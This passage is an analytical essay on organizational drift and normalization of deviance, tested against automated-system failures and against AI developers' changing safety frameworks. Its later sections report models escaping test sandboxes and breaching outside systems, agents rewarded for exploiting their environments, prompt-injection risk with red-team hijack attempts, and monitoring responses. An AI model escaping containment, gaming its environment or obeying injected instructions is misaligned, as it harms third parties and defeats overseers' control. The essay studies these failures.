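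The trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it judged the model partly by the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem. This is another case of contaminated labels, this time from pleased users rather than tired reviewers. Like NASA's engineers, the testers had hunches that carried less weight than numbers.

The episode is a weaker example of organizational drift. It was one decision with visible results within days, and OpenAI does not describe a series of launches in which testers' doubts counted for less each time. The company also tightened its standard in response, committing to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. Organizations that used ChatGPT had less protection. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A manager who used ChatGPT for second opinions that week would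 have received more agreeable ones, and might well have rated them higher.

### Where the two drifts share only a name

Organizations can gradually come to accept a lower standard, but models do not. A model's accuracy can fall because the world has changed, even though its parameters have not, and it can just as easily rise if the new cases are easier. Rasmussen's pressure for efficiency pushes an organization in one direction, and covariate shift has no equivalent. A supplier's update usually changes a model suddenly. Evidence that models drift is therefore not evidence that the organizations using them do, and an organization can retrain its model every month while its reviewers keep getting worse.

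Model drift and organizational drift affect each other only when reviewers' decisions serve as labels, alarm thresholds follow recent results, or predictions influence outcomes. A weather service has hardly any of these links. Its forecasts don't affect the rain, and a gauge records what falls, so its error figures would stay accurate even if staff stopped checking the model's output. A hospital or a lender may have all three links. If the two kinds of drift do feed each other this way, organizations with an independent record of outcomes should discover a failing model sooner than those that rely on their reviewers' decisions, even if the reviewers are equally careless. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of organization the same deliberately degraded model in a trial and timing how long each takes to notice.

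## Testing the pattern on failures in organizations that relied on automated outputs

None of the best-documented failures fits the drift account completely, and the two largest fit it badly. In the British Post Office's Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, people warned of problems for years and officials dismissed them, which looks more like knowing neglect than gradual change that nobody noticed. Neither case involved modern AI, but in both an organization trusted automated outputs over the people who disputed them. The drift account fits better when lawyers file citations invented by AI. Too little is public about the outages that Amazon linked to AI-assisted changes to tell whether it fits them.

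The five questions for telling drift from learning are whether there was an earlier standard, whether it loosened in steps, whether people took a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety, whether insiders saw the practice as normal, and whether the bodies meant to object relaxed their standards too.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office held the postmasters who ran the branches liable, and many went to court. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015. The BBC reports that more than 900 people were wrongly accused.

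Postmasters raised the alarm about false shortfalls, but they were also the people suspected of taking the money, so their complaints would have sounded like excuses. The Post Office attributed Horizon's errors to crimes by postmasters, unlike NASA's engineers, who had explained O-ring erosion as harmless.

When postmasters repaid shortfalls or courts convicted them, the Horizon software appeared to have been right, much as a model appears right when a careless reviewer approves its output. But theft and a software fault can both leave a branch with less cash than the computer expects, and only an independent check of the transactions could have distinguished the two.

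The government set up an inquiry in 2020, and it gained the power to compel evidence the following year (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published a first volume in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes his finding that senior and less senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. This finding supports two different theories: that staff concealed a fault they knew about, or that structural secrecy kept them from learning of a fault they should have known about.

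Other findings suggest concealment rather than drift. *no ordinary scandal* (2025), a news summary of the first volume of the inquiry's report, says that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses or gains. It also quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that the system's data were accurate. If people knew of the faults from the start, the organization had no safe early period from which to drift.

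The Post Office (2025) describes the scandal in terms closer to Dekker's. Its chair, Nigel Railton, apologized unequivocally and said that the scandal was "not one event" and that many people had made choices over two decades. Since each conviction made it harder to admit that the earlier ones were unsafe, this account may help explain why the scandal lasted so long, but it doesn't explain how the scandal began.

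The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report covers only the human impact and compensation (*Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025), so it is not a full account of who knew what. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

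### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, in which officials took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and truthfully reported it. The scheme would then treat the benefits as overpaid and demand money back.

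Anyone who checks the arithmetic can see this fault before a letter goes out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme began as a pilot that year and grew in later budgets.

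The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

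The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists victims, public servants, community organizations and legal experts among those who raised concerns "over and over again". The statement came from the political opponents of the ministers responsible, but The New Daily also reports evidence to the commission that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Officials set these warnings aside more than they reinterpreted them.

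Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and says people had taken little interest in whether the scheme was legal. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that she also criticized the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Office and the information commissioner's office, two of the bodies that might have stopped the scheme.

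Robodebt fits the drift pattern in part. The scheme expanded in steps, and the watchdogs failed. But the scheme abandoned the important standard, that a debt needs evidence, all at once at the start. The evidence also supports the "amoral calculator" model more than it did at NASA, because the expected savings were the reason for the scheme and officials had heard that it might be illegal. But ignoring legal advice does not necessarily mean weighing the penalty, and some officials may have assumed that a programme already running must be lawful.

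### Invented citations in court filings

Since late 2022, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents citing cases that an AI had made up. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

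The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Since the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, he must have added about a quarter of those since then. The drop from the second quarter to the third was only 14 per cent. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not become steadily rarer, though the test is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count can't show whether each one is becoming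 riskier.

Most of these cases cannot be organizational drift. About 60 per cent involve people without a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found that in 114 American cases involving lawyers, 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or small. The few large firms are more informative because they had written rules.

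Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologized to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for hallucinated material in a court filing. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that staff had not followed the firm's rules for using AI and that a separate review of citations missed the errors. The opposing lawyers found the errors.

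Another large firm, Gordon Rees, repaid more than $55,000 in legal fees after a similar lapse. In September 2025 it adopted a rule that staff must check the citations in every brief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. Above the Law (2026) reported in February that an opponent had accused the firm of repeating the lapse.

A Delaware case shows most clearly how a rule can exist without anyone following it. Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025 and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo used an AI search tool to help draft a brief, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed it in January 2026 without checking the authorities himself.

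The other side reported fabricated quotations five days later. Rollo's side filed a correction the next day, but in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the correction had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". She later ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards.

Practical drift, in which local practice moves away from a central design, describes these firms fairly well. Their written rules became stricter while some lawyers' checking fell short of them. But nobody has shown that the checking declined gradually. There is no published measure of how carefully these lawyers checked their first AI-assisted filings, so each lapse could equally have been a single bad decision under time pressure.

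Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026) that he was short of time and took a "shortcut" by asking a second chatbot to verify what the first had written. The court fined him $5,000, having already fined him $2,500 for the same offence.

Structural secrecy also explains little about a British insolvency case described by the UK Human Rights Blog (2026). An AI tool produced false text for a rule and apparently also displayed a warning that its answer might be wrong. The lawyer saw the output but did not act properly on the warning. After the court spotted the false text, a second letter described it as a "summary conclusion" and did not disclose its source. In both this case and Rollo's, the evasion came after the error, whereas people at the Post Office defended the system for years.

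The institutions meant to catch false citations in court filings have become stricter. California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed a similar rule for anyone who signs a filing. The ABA Journal reports that judges now also criticize lawyers who fail to point out an opponent's fake citations, and in at least two cases have refused them fees or other relief. Because opponents have a strong reason to look for errors, litigation exposes careless reviewers faster than most office work does. But an error can still go unnoticed if the opponent doesn't look for it, or if the filing misdescribes a real case.

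### Outages at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reports that the company blamed "a software code deployment". An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

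Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after Kiro, its AI coding tool, deleted and recreated a coding environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*.

Amazon disputes that AI was behind the trend and told reporters that the review was "part of normal business". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's position that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. This distinction matters for judging the coding tools, but much less for judging reliance on them, because an engineer who acts on an AI's wrong answer has also failed to catch an error.

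The phrase "AI-assisted" is weak evidence against AI, though. If AI helps with 60 per cent of a company's changes, it should turn up in about 60 per cent of the incidents even if it makes no difference to the risk. To show whether it does, Amazon would need to publish the failure rates of changes made with and without AI, preferably for similar jobs.

Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* also reports a 90-day "code safety reset". Cook and Rasmussen would expect these controls to loosen once things are quiet, so the useful evidence would come after the 90 days. Senior engineers have limited time, and AI can increase the amount of code waiting for their approval. If they start approving changes faster, Amazon will have drifted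 even though its written rule has not changed.

It remains unproven that drift caused the outages themselves. If safeguards for a new practice never existed, engineers could not have departed from them, and the failures may simply have resulted from adopting a tool before anyone knew how to control it.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people in a storm's path about an extra day to prepare.

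Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and did about as well on their strength. The forecasters were not simply copying the model, because then their errors would have matched. Their caution probably made their forecasts less accurate, but it kept their judgement separate, so it could be compared with the model's.

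Feedback on weather forecasts is fast because anyone can score a five-day forecast five days later. It is reliable because a forecast doesn't affect the path of a storm and outsiders can do the scoring. The Post Office had neither advantage. It used Horizon's figures to accuse people, then treated the results of those accusations as proof that the figures were right.

Safety depends on whether people evacuate as well as on the accuracy of the forecast. Two seasons are a short record, and the model's average scores could be good even if it forecasts a rare kind of storm poorly. Forecasters might also lose skill as they rely more on the model, and this would not show up in the scores until the model failed.

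### The cases compared

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Invented citations | Amazon outages | Hurricane forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier standard? | No safer early period on record | Yes, the law | Yes, the duty to check | Not for new uses of AI | Yes, the accuracy of earlier models |
| Did it loosen in steps? | No | No, it fell at once, then use grew | Unknown | Unknown | No |
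| Did silence count as evidence? | No, but repayments and convictions may have | No, critics were loud | Possibly | Unknown | No, each storm is a test |
| Did insiders see it as normal? | Some did, others knew of faults | Some did, others objected | Some lawyers may have | No, managers called it a problem | Yes, AI is a routine tool |
| Did the objectors move too? | Courts failed from early on | Watchdogs failed | No, courts became stricter | No, managers tightened review | No, forecasters kept their own judgement |
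| Does drift fit? | Mostly not | In part | In part | Unproven | No sign of it |

Four of these five cases are known because something went wrong in public. The table leaves out any organization that would give the same answers as the law firms but whose AI never happened to invent a court case. It also leaves out any that loosened its checks, found by testing that this was safe, and told nobody. Hurricane forecasting only partly makes up for these gaps, because it is unusually easy to measure. The comparison can show that drift is a poor explanation of a particular failure, but not how often drifting organizations fail.

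The amount of evidence also affects the verdicts. Robodebt's investigators obtained more than 958,000 documents and Horizon's obtained 2.2 million pages, and these cases show the clearest signs of knowing neglect. Outsiders know about Amazon mostly from leaked notes and the company's own statements. Drift may seem more plausible there partly because nobody outside the company has seen who knew what. But more documents don't always strengthen the case for misconduct. Vaughan moved away from that explanation after reading NASA's archive.

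A fairer test would follow every law firm that adopted AI in a given year, starting before any had got into trouble, and measure annually how many citations each firm's lawyers open before filing. Charlotin's database can't be used for this because it includes only people who were caught.

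## Drift in the companies that build AI

AI developers are easier than law firms to study before a disaster, because the leading developers publish their safety rules and anyone can compare successive versions. In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that these companies already show the conditions that preceded three disasters.

### Four mechanisms and three accidents

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay, until people who urge caution have to prove that something is wrong. Past success gives false assurance when people take a lack of disasters as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from reaching those who could act on them. Independent oversight weakens as regulators grow closer to the companies they regulate. Barkett and colleagues use the Challenger disaster mainly to illustrate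 production pressure and false assurance, Three Mile Island to illustrate structural secrecy, and the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the loss of oversight.

When Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

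The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees, acting as its representatives, do much of the safety analysis it was supposed to oversee, an arrangement known as self-certification. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

Barkett and colleagues see the same mechanisms in AI. Developers compete with one another while their governments compete over national security. Developers cite benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and each release makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard for the next model. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases. Developers also write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

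The parallel with self-certification is the most convincing part of this argument. "Erosion" is a less suitable word, because the FAA lost an independence it once had, whereas AI developers never had a regulator of that kind. A lack of oversight can be just as dangerous as a loss of it, but it isn't drift. If anything, legal oversight of AI developers has been growing. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices match new rules in California and the European Union.

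Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. That sounds more like Perrow's explanation, in which managers use their power, than Vaughan's, in which people sincerely believe they are safe.

### How to tell learning from normalization

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Normalization could explain resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies, but so could a company learning under difficult conditions. The full record of a drift exists only after the failure. Barkett and colleagues also chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. It is also often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all, whereas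 an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring.

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for distinguishing learning from normalization of deviance. Changes to a company's safety policy should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. They also expect normalization to make procedures more permissive and to entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors, while learning should leave capability thresholds "qualified or strengthened".

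The word "qualified" is too generous. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the revision, a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic's reason is sensible because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and the test would count it as learning either way.

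### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its public record of changes. One was that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had improved the evaluations, so the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Another was that some evaluations had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer between current models and dangerous ones. Nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, so the new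 version replaced it with a more general requirement.

In all four cases Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal. This is close to Vaughan's five-step sequence. The interval doubled in a single step, as it did for Alaska Airlines' wear check in 1985. However, the same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough from danger. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who opposed launching.

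In May 2025 Anthropic activated its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because few employees could steal a model and the main threats at that level did not depend on theft.

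The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy's third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. It also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals against which the company will grade its own progress.

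Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge but no one knew how dangerous they were. Governments had moved slowly. One company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for later models on its own. And if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

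These reasons mix safety information with competition. Anthropic had learned from experience that the tests were ambiguous. The argument about pausing concerns competitors, but Anthropic says the situation "has not yet arisen", so the company was anticipating its rivals' behaviour rather than responding to it. The policy also now contains the kind of provision that Barkett and colleagues associate with normalization. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. If its competitors can all make such a case, it will match them. If neither condition holds, it does not promise to delay, but says it would strongly consider doing so.

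GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, finds in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is fair as long as the company understands the risk it is accepting, unlike NASA with the O-rings.

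Later changes both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted risk reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees see them. According to Anthropic (2026), the July version was still in force on 2 December.

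The policy also requires an outside review of Anthropic's compliance about once a year. It will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A review of that kind would have missed the problem at NASA. The reviews of the risk reports are more promising because they cover the company's reasoning.

### OpenAI's framework and the problem of timing

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the revision's aims as a sharper focus on specific risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) highlighted a provision that allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if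 a rival releases high-risk AI. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the framework was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision because one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during testing, and because OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so, and would need stronger safeguards.

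| Change | Reason given | Circumstances | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its evaluation interval, October 2024 | Rushed tests are worse | It had just missed a deadline | Looser |
| OpenAI allows for adjusting to rivals, April 2025 | Clearer guidance, for the revision as a whole | Applies if a rival releases high-risk AI | Looser |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Theft by staff is not the main threat | The standard took effect that month | Looser |
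| Anthropic separates its own plans from industry recommendations, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, less careful rivals | Harder safeguards were approaching | Looser promises, more reporting |
| OpenAI expands its monitoring, August 2026 | The breach and Astra's abilities | The same | Stricter |

OpenAI's expanded monitoring clearly fits learning, and its provision about rivals fits normalization. The three changes at Anthropic fit neither very well. Anthropic made them when a rule had just become hard to keep or was about to become so, and the test of Barkett and colleagues doesn't cover that situation. Two weeks before the February rewrite, for example, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

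A company has the most to gain from relaxing a rule when the rule is about to stop it from doing something it wants to do. Its staff also learn then whether the rule makes sense, so the timing of a change can't show whether self-interest or learning was the stronger motive. The direction of the changes may be more informative. A company that is learning should find that some of its rules were too lenient and others too strict, and it should not need an accident to find the lenient ones. Anthropic partly meets this standard, because it added thresholds in 2024 and 2025 without an accident to prompt it. OpenAI's clearest tightening came after a breach.

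### Known weaknesses in AI agents

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, but standards could also slip in ordinary products. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, December 2025) drew attention to an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that companies treat AI models' output as reliable when it is known not to be, especially when an attacker can hide instructions in what a model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies let agents take more consequential actions and skip human oversight. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". According to daily.dev's summary of the essay (*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*), Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge such weaknesses but release the products under competitive pressure.

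This claim is easier to test than the one about whole companies because it relies on the old computer security standard that a program should have no more access than it needs. Rehberger is also right that a year without attacks doesn't show that a system is secure. It is even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 safe launches were, because attackers choose when to strike and may wait until agents control something worth stealing.

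Deliberate attacks give much better evidence of a system's security than an absence of reported incidents. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's coding agent and failed every time, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4 per cent. That bound applies only to similar attacks, and a real attacker can make thousands of attempts.

Rehberger's use of Vaughan's term is more doubtful. A vendor that publicly acknowledges a weakness and ships the product anyway is knowingly taking a risk. That is closer to the behavior of an amoral calculator than to normalization, because the vendor has not come to believe that the weakness is harmless. Normalization may better describe the vendor's customers, if they read the warning once, see nothing happen for a year and then give the agent access to their email.

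### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to be offline, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days. The models reached production servers and downloaded private code.

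OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

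This looks like a short version of Vaughan's sequence. There was a clear standard that the sandbox should have no internet access, and after the sandbox failed, staff looked at a further warning and carried on. But the episode lasted only weeks, and whether it was normalization depends mostly on what the on-call staff believed. If they knew about the escape in May and regarded such escapes as routine, they had normalized it. If nobody had told them, the cause was closer to structural secrecy. They may also just have misjudged one alert.

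Normalization is more plausible because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. People who often see agents cheat in tests might treat an escape as another example of a familiar research problem, as NASA's engineers treated foam damage as a maintenance problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, staff first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

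The gap in monitoring is a weaker example of drift. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every test in which models used tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model that escaped. OpenAI had never applied this monitoring to that model, so nobody had to relax it for the gap to appear.

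Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several developers, including OpenAI, whose models had escaped safeguards during testing. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models had entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Similar failures at competing companies suggest a shared cause, such as models improving faster than the environments built to contain them. That would shrink the safety margin even if every company kept its standards the same.

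In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors all training and testing of its more capable models with tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This means they have to justify continuing, whereas in June they let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

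The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Because this expense is constant and visible, Rasmussen would expect such a safeguard to decay.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Whether the change increases structural secrecy depends on how much information reaches that person, which an organization chart can't show.

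### Does awareness protect against drift?

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) links to a separate investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. NASA, by contrast, kept quiet about the Challenger teleconference. In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

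More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who had come to see current practice as normal would be unlikely to sign it. But the letter appeared about a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, so it may be better evidence of how staff felt after the news than before it.

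This evidence counts against normalization of deviance, which requires insiders to accept the danger as normal. It counts much less against drift into failure, because Rasmussen's gradients can move an organization even when its staff are worried, as long as each of them has a good reason to take the next step. Anthropic's argument that the least careful developer would set the pace if a careful one paused is such a reason, and it may be correct.

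NASA lost Columbia seven years after Vaughan's book appeared, for much the same reasons it had lost Challenger, which gives little reason to trust that awareness alone will prevent drift. Barkett and colleagues conclude that awareness is not enough while organizational structures stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

Anthropic keeps its 2023 policy online beside the current one. This openness lets outsiders measure the company against its original standard and not just against the last version, but they may not be able to hold it to that standard. The employees who signed the letter addressed it to the government, evidently because they doubted that their companies could slow down by themselves.

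## Leading indicators of a shrinking safety margin

Comparing versions of a written policy can show that a company has changed its rules, but not that its staff now follow them less carefully. Many organizations rely on incident reports to detect that kind of change. Dekker thinks such reports add little in very safe industries, because people report what seems unusual to them, so they are unlikely to report a practice that everyone follows.

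Mechanics at Alaska Airlines had no reason to report greasing the jackscrew in the dark or getting inconsistent measurements of its wear, since both happened all the time. Dekker argues that staff would not have reported these things even without fear of punishment. He rejects the assumption that minor incidents and major accidents have the same causes, and concludes that accidents in very safe systems follow from normal work. René Amalberti, a safety researcher he quotes, writes that such accidents tend to happen without a serious breakdown or mistake.

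This doesn't apply everywhere. NASA had records of repeated O-ring erosion, but its engineers misread them. Many uses of AI are much less safe than flying, so organizations should still be able to learn a lot from incident reports about them. But a reviewer who approves AI drafts after a glance is in the same position as the mechanics. If all the reviewer's colleagues do the same, nobody will report it.

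### Measuring the safeguards themselves

Companies that run refineries and chemical plants try to solve this problem by measuring their safeguards directly. A lagging indicator counts failures, while a leading indicator warns of a shrinking safety margin before harm occurs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends using both kinds of indicator for every critical safeguard in *Developing process safety indicators* (HSE, 2006). Much like Dekker, it reasons that most systems deteriorate over time, and that senior managers are often surprised by a major accident because they "sincerely believed" that the controls were working.

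The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed the need for better indicators. An independent panel criticized BP for treating a lack of personal injuries as evidence of safety (Payne, Véchot and Ashraf, 2023, *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*). Hopkins (2009) explains that most injuries come from falls, vehicles and similar hazards, so injury statistics show little about how well a company controls explosive materials. Counting spelling mistakes in AI drafts would be an equally poor way to track dangerous errors.

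Tracking leading indicators is now standard practice in these industries. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, last revised in 2021, sorts indicators into four tiers, from serious accidents down to daily operating discipline. It designates the top two as suitable for public reporting and the lower two for internal use, so the public mostly sees lagging indicators.

HSE defines a leading indicator as a routine check that people are carrying out key activities "as intended". But the standard they are checked against can also drift. Alaska Airlines could have scored 100 per cent for greasing the jackscrew on schedule, no matter how long the scheduled intervals became. A record of the thread's wear would have been a better indicator because it would have measured the safety margin directly.

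### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

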